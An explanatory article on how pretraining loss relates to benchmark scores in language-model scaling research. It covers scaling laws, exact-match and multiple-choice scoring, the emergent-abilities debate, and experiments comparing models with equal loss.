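# Upstream and Downstream Metrics in AI Scaling Research, and When a Rising Score Measures Capability

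## What upstream and downstream metrics measure

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining, and people then use it to answer questions, write programs or translate. An upstream metric measures how well the model does the pretraining task itself, usually by testing its predictions on text it has not seen before. A downstream metric measures how well the model does a task people want done, or a test that stands in for that task.

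The distinction matters most in scaling research, which studies what happens as developers increase a model's scale, meaning its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training text and training computation. Upstream metrics improve with scale along smooth curves, which researchers can extend to models nobody has built yet. Downstream metrics sometimes do the same, but sometimes they stay flat, jump or get worse.

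### Next-token prediction and its loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To score the model, researchers run it on text it was not trained on and average the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave each actual token. This average is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

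Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

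Both numbers weight every token equally, regardless of its meaning. In "the invoice comes to 418 euros", a token in "418" counts as much as the token for "the", even though the person paying the invoice cares only about the amount.

Losses are also comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out that comparing models with different pretraining data requires a common validation text, and that the choice of text can reverse the conclusion. They plotted scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, against loss. The RedPajama training corpus looked better than the C4 corpus when the validation text was ordinary web text, but worse when it was program code.

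### The loss scaling law

Loss became the standard yardstick because of a regularity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, so long as the other ingredients are not in short supply. With ample data, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. They concluded that most of a growing budget should go into bigger models. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and disagreed: parameters and data should grow at the same rate. They also fitted the formula that became the usual form of the law:

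L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a", for example, several words are reasonable, and no amount of scale can determine which one the writer chose. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite network, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Each doubling of N or D shrinks the corresponding term by a fixed fraction, but neither term ever reaches zero.

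The original constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published figure and traced the problem to rounding and a fitting procedure that stopped too early. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, doubling N reduces the size penalty by 21%, and doubling D reduces the data penalty by 22%. The table applies them to DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla and to one imaginary model.

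| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Imaginary | 20 billion | 3 trillion | 0.1260 | 0.0569 | 2.0001 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same computation to train, and by the formula their losses differ by 0.026 nats, a little over one percent. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla. The two models also differed in their optimiser and mix of training text, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. Still, nobody could have predicted a gain of seven or eight points from such a small difference in loss without a good deal of other information.

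The imaginary model has the same predicted loss as Gopher with a fourteenth of the parameters. Such models are common. Hoffmann's budget rule is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, but developers now deliberately go far past it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget, whereas a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use afterwards. Very different models can therefore have the same loss, and only experiments can show whether they do the same tasks equally well.

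*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is unclear why cross-entropy should follow a power law at all. The smooth curve also depends on tuning the models well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saw no law when they tried only four training configurations at each model size. With 256 configurations, they found an accurate law from models as small as four million parameters.

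### Benchmarks and their scoring rules

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule that turns a model's responses into a number. The strictest common rule is exact match, which gives credit only if the model's answer equals the reference answer. Researchers use it for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and for the trivia questions of TriviaQA. An arithmetic answer that is off by one gets no credit. Programming tests such as HumanEval run the model's code and also give all-or-nothing credit for each problem. Their "pass@1" score is the share of problems that the model solves in a single attempt.

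Evaluators often score multiple-choice tests using the probabilities a model assigns to the options, without having it write an answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the evaluator rescales the probabilities of the available options so that they add up to one and marks the item correct if the right option has the largest share. Because a model that knows nothing still gets some items right, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) converts a raw accuracy Q into (Q − chance)/(1 − chance), so that guessing scores zero and perfect accuracy scores one. MMLU questions have four options, so chance is 25%, and Gopher's 60.0% becomes 0.47 while Chinchilla's 67.6%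 becomes 0.57.

Human preference can be measured without an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, one of the evaluations that Ren, Basart and colleagues examined in *Safetywashing* (2024), a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. These ratings have no ceiling, depend on which other models are in the pool, and combine everything that affects a user's preference, including correctness, tone, length and willingness to answer. A related test, MT-Bench, consists of 80 multi-turn conversations and uses a language model as the judge.

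To compare a benchmark with scale across many models, researchers often use rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's. They rank the models once by scale and once by score, and ask how well the two orders agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models, then, provided there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If five models, in order of increasing training compute, score 31, 40, 38, 55 and 70, only the second and third are out of order, so the squared rank differences (Σd²) sum to 2 and the rank correlation ρ is 0.9. ρ is 1 when the compute and score orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near zero when they are unrelated. Because ρ depends only on ranks, scores of 31.0, 31.4, 31.2, 31.5 and 31.9 also give 0.9. A high rank correlation can therefore accompany a gain too small to notice.

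### What "upstream" refers to

"Upstream" has several uses that are easy to confuse. In research on language-model scaling, it refers to the pretraining data. In a footnote to *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) define upstream metrics as "the metrics computed on the pretraining dataset" and downstream as "the finetuning task or metrics computed on it". Finetuning is further training on a narrower job, in their case translation. Krajewski and colleagues count any benchmark as downstream, with or without finetuning.

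In work on transfer learning in computer vision, where researchers train a model on one image task and then try it on others, "upstream" often refers to accuracy on the first task. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) gathered more than 4,800 such experiments. They measured upstream accuracy as how often the model picks the right label in the pretraining task, for example on JFT, a collection of 303 million images. This accuracy rises as models improve, up to a maximum of 100%. As it rose, accuracy on most downstream tasks levelled off well below 100%. They also found many pairs of models in which the one with higher upstream accuracy did worse downstream.

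Ren and colleagues use "upstream" differently, to mean a general ability that supposedly lies behind a model's results on many benchmarks. They estimate this ability statistically from benchmark scores, including MMLU and GSM8K, so it is based entirely on what a scaling researcher would call downstream metrics. When they write that a safety benchmark correlates with upstream capabilities, they are relating one set of test scores to another, without using pretraining loss.

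### What "improves monotonically" refers to

A score improves monotonically if it never turns back as something else advances. Everything hangs on the something else.

A score can be monotonic in compute, in loss, or in a model's position within a population of released models. To test the first, a researcher trains one recipe at several sizes, or for several lengths of time, and checks whether the score ever drops as size or training time increases. For loss, the test is whether the score always rises as loss falls. Released models come from different companies, which use different data and different post-training, so nobody expects perfect order among them, and "monotonic" then means only a high rank correlation.

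A score can meet one of these criteria but not another, for example by improving with scale without being a function of loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) describes experiments on artificial languages in which downstream accuracy kept rising with model size even after adding parameters no longer lowered the loss.

Isik and colleagues found a greater mismatch between loss and task performance. They pretrained a three-billion-parameter model only on English text and finetuned it to translate English into French. With more pretraining, the task loss (cross-entropy on the correct translations instead of on general text) fell steadily. The BLEU score, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation, fluctuated and sometimes got worse. When half the pretraining text was French, both measures improved. The mismatch appeared only when the pretraining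 text suited the task poorly and the finetuning set was fairly small. In the English-only case, someone who tracked only the loss would have judged the additional English text worth using.

A correlation across a population of models can also mislead in the opposite direction. For example, one company's three models might score 60, 58 and 56 as they get larger, while a second company's three models, all larger still, score 80, 78 and 76. Within each family, the score falls as size increases. Across all six models, the rank correlation between size and score is +0.54 because the second company did something better, which may not have been making its models larger.

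### Capability and propensity

Benchmarks also differ in whether they are meant to measure capabilities or propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks to maximise output, but tends to give certain work to people of one gender or age. The system finds the best allocation when gender and age are absent from the problem, but fails to when they are included. This failure comes from a propensity, and a stronger optimiser with the same leaning would still make the same mistake.

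Psychologists who design tests model the probability of success on a capability item as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test taker's ability, b the item's difficulty, a the sharpness of the transition and σ the S-shaped logistic function. In this model, the probability of success always rises with ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that many propensities need a different curve, with success likely only when the propensity falls within a band. One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, and a system that is too reckless or too timid misses it. The capability model is monotonic in a latent ability that nobody observes directly, and this doesn't by itself imply anything about how success changes with compute.

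Hoffmann and colleagues measured a propensity, toxicity, as well as capabilities. They had Gopher and Chinchilla each write 25,000 passages without a prompt and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Gopher's mean score was 0.081 and Chinchilla's was 0.087. They call this difference negligible, although the two models are almost eight points apart on MMLU, and they took it to suggest that toxicity in unprompted text is largely independent of loss. The comparison covers one pair of models and one kind of output, so it shows only that a propensity can stay nearly the same while capability scores rise.

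In practice, a single score often reflects both capability and propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A model that refuses a question and a model that cannot answer it may both score zero, but safety evaluators need to distinguish them. *PropensityBench* is designed to measure whether models would pursue harmful actions if they had the means. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice also directs AI developers to examine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as a source of risk beyond capabilities.

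### From a rising score to a capability

Researchers keep both kinds of metric because loss is easier to forecast and task scores are more informative about what a model can do. Loss follows a formula, so a developer can estimate it before paying for a large training run. But Schaeffer and colleagues note that pretraining loss is hard to translate into anything society cares about, such as effects on jobs or the potential for harm. A loss of 1.97 nats, for example, doesn't show whether a model can find a bug in a payment system. Task scores come much closer to showing this, but much of the literature has called them noisy and unreliable for forecasting, which Krajewski and colleagues dispute.

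The test designers' curve shows only that if an item measures a capability, then more of that capability means more success. The popular inference reverses this and replaces ability with compute, loss or rank in a league table, concluding that a score measures a capability because it rises steadily with scale. The inference is tempting because a benchmark score that climbs as dependably as loss falls seems to be tracking whatever scale improves. Ren and colleagues make a version of it explicit when they write that if a safety benchmark correlates highly with general ability across models, "the benchmark likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes".

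## How scoring rules turn a smooth loss into smooth, sudden or erratic scores

The shape of a rising score curve depends partly on the scoring rule, so it can't be attributed to the model's capability alone. Researchers worked out how much the rule contributes during a debate about "emergent abilities" that is still not entirely settled.

Wei, Tay and colleagues started the argument with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which collected cases where small models did no better than chance and large ones did far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models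 did the same at 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 failed to beat chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change in design.

Loss fell smoothly across the same range of model sizes, so the jumps in score needed explaining. Wei and colleagues suggested that scoring long answers by exact match might hide steady improvement. They judged this "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require long answers.

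### Exact match on long answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule could account for both kinds of jump. For exact match, they reasoned that if a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability of about p^L. The table shows this for ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
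|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

On a ten-token answer, raising the probability p of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the errors from five to two on average and raises the exact-match score by eleven points. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.99 removes nearly all of the remaining errors and raises the score by eighty points. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the slope of this curve as L·p^(L−1), where L is the number of tokens. For ten tokens, a one-percentage-point increase in p raises the exact-match score by about 0.02 points when p is 0.5 and 6.3 points when p is 0.95.

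The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo admit is false. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* avoids this assumption by defining each step's probability as the chance that it succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. The product of these probabilities is by definition the chance that every step succeeds, though the probabilities can differ between steps.

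Token edit distance counts the tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, which is roughly what the third column of the table shows. It changes linearly with p. If the metric explanation is right, scoring the same answers by edit distance instead of exact match should turn a jump into a gentle slope. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped, while edit distance improved steadily.

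"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also attributes sudden jumps in scores to small test sets. A model that gets each token right with probability p = 0.5 gets a ten-token answer right about once in 1,024 attempts, so on a test of 100 questions it will usually score zero, the same as a model that has learned nothing. With more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length n at about the rate predicted by the formula pⁿ.

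Under this formula, for accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%, the total loss on the answer must fall from 2.30 nats to 0.105, a factor of 22 regardless of the answer's length. If loss follows a power law, a longer answer therefore delays the rise but doesn't make it steeper on the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use for model size. The steepness depends on how fast the loss on that particular task falls.

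The loss on three-digit addition fell very fast as models grew. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, quote accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If accuracy equals e^(−loss) and all sums are equally hard, the losses on the whole answer were about 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 nats. Each doubling of parameters cut the loss on addition by 40 to 50 percent. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, a doubling cuts the loss on general text by about 5 percent. At that rate, raising accuracy on addition from 10% to 90% would take about sixty doublings. So exact match can make rapid, steady improvement look like a jump, but it can't explain why addition improved so much faster than text prediction.

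### How common metric effects are

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also looked at BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed emergent abilities came. Over 92% of the cases in a list that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules. But BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and the jumps tended to be missing under the other rules. When they rescored LaMDA's public outputs on multiple-choice tasks with apparent jumps, using the Brier score, which gives credit for probabilities (the next part defines it), the jumps disappeared.

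To produce jumps in scores on purpose, they then trained small networks to compress and rebuild images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead scored the same networks by counting the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Berti and colleagues object to part of this evidence. The automatic search of BIG-Bench counted a case as emergent only if its "emergence score" exceeded 100. This score divides the total rise across a model family by the median step between neighbouring models, so four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. They also object that the plots made with larger test sets have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. Both objections seem fair, but neither affects the hand-labelled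 list or the LaMDA result. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed only that some published emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models cannot have them.

### From a log probability to a multiple-choice mark

Multiple-choice tests have no long answer, but getting from loss to a mark still takes several steps. Schaeffer and colleagues, in their later study of why downstream scores are hard to predict, followed the steps one at a time:

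1. The model gives the correct answer a log probability, measured against everything else it could have written. This is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
2. Taking the exponential turns it into a probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share among them.
4. The evaluator turns the shares into a mark, using either all-or-nothing accuracy or the Brier score. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 in a weather journal, adds up the squared errors: (1 − share)² for the correct option, plus share² for each wrong one. Zero is perfect, and complete confidence in a wrong option scores 2.

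They tested this on five families of open models and twelve well-known benchmarks. For each question, they computed the correlation across models between training compute and the score at each step. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Taking the exponential didn't change the rank correlations, because it preserves the models' order. After normalizing over the listed options, only about 40% of questions were still above 0.75. Moving to the Brier score changed little, and moving to accuracy lowered the correlations again. On other benchmarks, the correlations declined in much the same order.

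The damage happens at the third step because that step introduces the wrong options. For example, two models, one larger than the other, might answer a question with two listed options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the correct answer (nats) | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Correct answer's share | 0.67 | 0.44 |
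| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability and so has a lower loss, but it gets the question wrong because its probability for the wrong answer grew faster. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options usually gain probability together as compute grows. A plausible reason is that a better model recognises what sort of text belongs after the question. If the question is about a gas, the model gives the names of gases a higher probability, including the wrong ones.

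For any given probability of the correct answer, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of the wrong options ranged over many orders of magnitude. The model always gets the question right if the correct option has more than half of the options' total probability. Below that share, the result depends on how the rest is divided. If the correct option has 0.4, the model is right when three wrong options have 0.2 each, but wrong when one of them has the whole 0.6.

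These movements don't necessarily cancel out over a large test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another leaves the mark unchanged on most questions, but changes it on those where the correct option and a wrong one had similar probabilities. The effect on the average score depends on how many of these questions there are and which way their marks change. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

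The Brier score is continuous but can still be erratic. It removed LaMDA's jumps because it changes gradually as the correct option's share of the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55, whereas accuracy flips from 0 to 1. It did not restore the link with compute because that share already depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. In the table, the Brier score gets worse along with accuracy while the loss improves.

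### Averages over easy and hard questions

A benchmark reports an average over hundreds or thousands of questions, and the mixture of difficulties also shapes the curve. Suppose a model gets a question right once its loss on the answer falls below a threshold ε, and suppose this loss follows a power law in scale x, with a floor L∞: loss = L∞ + C·x^(−α). *Coupled Scaling* (2026) gives the scale at which the question flips from wrong to right:

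x = (C / (ε − L∞))^(1/α)

With a floor of 0.2 nats, a threshold of 0.7 (where the probability of the answer is about one half) and α = 0.3, a question with C = 1 flips at x = 10. With C = 2 it flips at about 100, and with C = 4 at about 1,000. Doubling C, the initial difficulty, multiplies the required scale by ten. Raising the floor from 0.2 to 0.45 does the same, and a question with a floor above 0.7 never flips. Small differences between questions can spread their turning points across several orders of magnitude.

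The benchmark's accuracy at any scale is the share of questions that have already flipped from wrong to right. If 100 questions have turning points bunched around a middle value, successive tenfold increases in compute might add 2, 14, 34, 34, 14 and 2 correct answers, and the score would rise to 2, 16, 50, 84, 98 and then 100. Many benchmarks follow this S-curve, which rises slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle, even though each question flips abruptly.

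The average score rises more steeply when a test's questions are similar in difficulty. Three-digit sums are all about equally hard, so their turning points lie close together and the average rises almost as suddenly as the score on a single sum. On a test that is half easy and half hard, the average rises, levels off and rises again, and somebody who measured only the middle stretch might conclude that scale had stopped helping. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that pooling easy and hard groups can hide smoother behaviour within each group and create an apparent threshold. Plotting the groups separately is an easy way to check for this.

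As models grow, their answers can also change from right to wrong, as in the two-option example. If enough answers do so over the same range of sizes, the overall score falls, which is one way to get inverse scaling.

### Abrupt skills inside a smooth loss

So far, the loss on each answer has been smooth, and scoring or averaging has changed its shape. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests nearly the reverse, that learning is abrupt and averaging makes it look smooth.

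They assume that a network learns separate facts and skills, which they call quanta, and that it either has a given quantum or doesn't. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful first. Finally, they assume that usefulness follows a power law, with the k-th quantum helping on a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If learning a quantum lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a, a model with the first n quanta has an average loss of about

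L = a + (b − a)/(α·ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

where ζ(α+1) is just the constant that makes the fractions add up to one. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and loss is a power law in size with exponent α. The smooth scaling curve is then a staircase with an enormous number of very small steps.

The steps are small because each skill affects so little of the text. Suppose a skill helps with one token in a million, and learning it cuts the loss on that token from 5 nats to 0.1. Average loss falls by about 0.000005 nats, too little to see on a plot. But the score on a benchmark made entirely of questions that need the skill could rise from zero to nearly perfect. This would also explain the rapid fall in loss on addition, if addition depends on a few quanta that models learn at about the same model size.

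Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism works on an artificial problem. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each of which was to say whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string added up to an odd or an even number. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. The total loss fell as a power law as the networks or the training set grew, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common subtasks. But they built this structure into the data, so the experiment shows only that abrupt learning can produce a smooth curve.

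Michaud and colleagues found a messier pattern in real language when they measured loss on about 10 million tokens with the Pythia models, an open family that EleutherAI trained at several sizes on the same text. For some tokens the loss fell suddenly at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain the gradual curves by supposing that most tokens benefit from many quanta, the discrete units it says models learn. But it then fits abrupt and gradual curves equally well, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything models learn is discrete probably their riskiest, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had no repeated runs at each size, so some of the sudden drops may be noise.

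*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss scales with parameters but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

If models learn some skills abruptly, some jumps should remain under any scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had already looked for such jumps in 2022, but their results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

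"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" reports that LaMDA's loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even at sizes where accuracy was still at chance. The lower loss doesn't necessarily show progress on the tasks. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the wrong answers also became more probable on average, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. A model can lower its loss this way without learning anything about the task. Suppose a model puts 0.99 on one of two options, picked at random. Its average loss on the correct answer is 2.31 nats, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both options 0.5, yet both will be right half the time. On the multiple-choice BIG-Bench tasks, accuracy rose substantially once the gap between the log probabilities of right and wrong answers widened.

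Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks with written answers using rules that give partial credit, including BLEU, and the jumps remained. But BLEU multiplies together its match rates for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so an answer without a matching run of four can score zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo point out that even a perfect three-word answer gets zero. In their simulations, small changes in the error rate per token caused sharp changes in BLEU and a related measure, ROUGE-L-Sum. A jump under BLEU is therefore weak evidence against the metric explanation.

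Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and, as training went on, tested them on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of Chinese exam questions. Accuracy stayed at chance until pretraining loss had fallen far enough, and then climbed. The same turning point appeared when they measured the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score instead. The Brier score had already been improving before that point, but they warn that this need not mean progress on the task. On four-option questions, a model can improve its average Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 by spreading its confidence evenly instead of putting it all on a random option, while its accuracy stays at 25%. Scores rose gradually after the turning point, so the results are evidence that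 models begin to improve on these exams only after a certain point, but not that they learn them suddenly.

Sharper changes appear inside individual training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on small tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. They plotted the probability of the single correct token, which isn't distorted by answer length or a list of options. This probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between consecutive saved checkpoints. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, though the timing also depended on the random seed.

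Baherwani and colleagues also traced the jump largely to changes in the model's attention, the part that determines how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 attention units from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, and recovered most of the improvement. In a separate experiment on an artificial problem, the loss on individual output tokens stayed level and then dropped suddenly, which a scoring rule can't explain because the drop is in the loss itself. When they gave the network the right attention pattern, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

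Other recent work agrees. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models began to memorise them suddenly as model size or the share of biographies increased, even when measured by loss. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the training runs still fell into separate groups of successes and failures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output changed together during training. This evidence is only suggestive, because measures such as word length don't directly measure performance on a task.

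So the metric explanation holds up reasonably well for the BIG-Bench jumps that started the argument, but it is wrong as a general account of how models learn. Most of the clean counterexamples come from small models, artificial data or changes over the course of training. It is much less clear how often a frontier model acquires a useful ability this abruptly.

### What a smoother score gains and loses

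A continuous score helps with forecasting because it changes while exact match is still stuck at zero. A developer whose small models all fail a ten-token task can't tell from exact match whether success is one model generation away or five. But if the chance of getting each token right has gone from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.8, the developer can extrapolate from that trend. The same applies to tests for dangerous abilities, where a run of zeros alone could be falsely reassuring.

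But the smoother score may no longer measure what people wanted to know. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. Token edit distance treats an answer of 2724 as nearly right because only one token is wrong, although the answer is off by 7,000. An answer of 9699 is off by only 25 but has three wrong digits. Exact match is crude, but it marks both answers wrong, which is appropriate for uses such as invoicing that need the correct sum.

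Long tasks make the difference larger. A program that carries out 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, finishes correctly about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes correctly about 95% of the time. The per-step improvement is less than one percentage point, but for somebody deciding whether to check every result by hand, it may determine whether the program is useful. In cases like this, the steep curve accurately describes how usefulness changes, even if nothing abrupt happened inside the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo allow for this when they say that the best metric depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether people's own judgments have thresholds.

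On multiple-choice tests, the log probability of the correct answer follows compute closely on most questions because it leaves out the wrong options, but the model's choice depends on those too. In the two-option example, this log probability rose just as the model started getting the question wrong.

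## Controlled training experiments: do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

A pretraining loss is an average, and two models can reach the same average in different ways. Suppose a tenth of the held-out text is code and the rest is prose. One model has a loss of 2.0 nats on both. Another has 2.1 on the prose and 1.1 on the code, which also averages 2.0. The second model gives a typical code token a probability of about 0.33, compared with 0.14 for the first, so we would expect it to write better programs.

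Finding out how often this happens requires experiments. A developer can reach a given loss with a larger model, a longer training run, a different network design or different training text. If models with equal loss have equal abilities however they were trained, the developer can compare recipes by loss alone, without running benchmarks. Otherwise, the recipe with the lower loss could produce the worse model. Several groups have trained models from scratch to test this. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they varied different parts of the recipe and tested the finished models in different ways.

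### Scores that follow loss across model sizes

Du and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained models on the same body of text (four parts English to one part Chinese), with the same tokenizer and network design, and changed only the number of parameters and the amount of training. Their three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 tasks by prompting, without finetuning. For each task, the points from all three models fell on a single curve of score against loss. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on both TriviaQA and HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

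That correlation is less decisive than it looks, because the checkpoints span nearly the whole of training. It would be close to −1 even if the largest model always scored two points more than the smallest at the same loss. The plots are better evidence. In the TriviaQA plot, for example, Du and colleagues could not distinguish the different models' points at a loss of about 2.00.

Checkpoints from the middle of a run are also not quite comparable with finished models, because developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each from scratch and to the end of its own schedule, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The results again fell on common curves. So did most of the values they read off published plots for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion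 parameters. The exception was the largest LLaMA, which did worse than the smaller ones at equal loss during the first tenth of its training. They suspect that smoothing in the published plots caused this, but they had no LLaMA checkpoints to confirm it.

### Loss thresholds

On eight of the 12 tasks, scores rose from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three main models scored at chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. With chance rescaled to zero, the score is zero while the loss L is above a threshold η. Below η, the score is f(L), which rises as L falls.

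A loss threshold implies a size threshold, but only for a given amount of training text. If loss follows L∞ + (N₀/N)^α at a fixed number of tokens, the score leaves chance at

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

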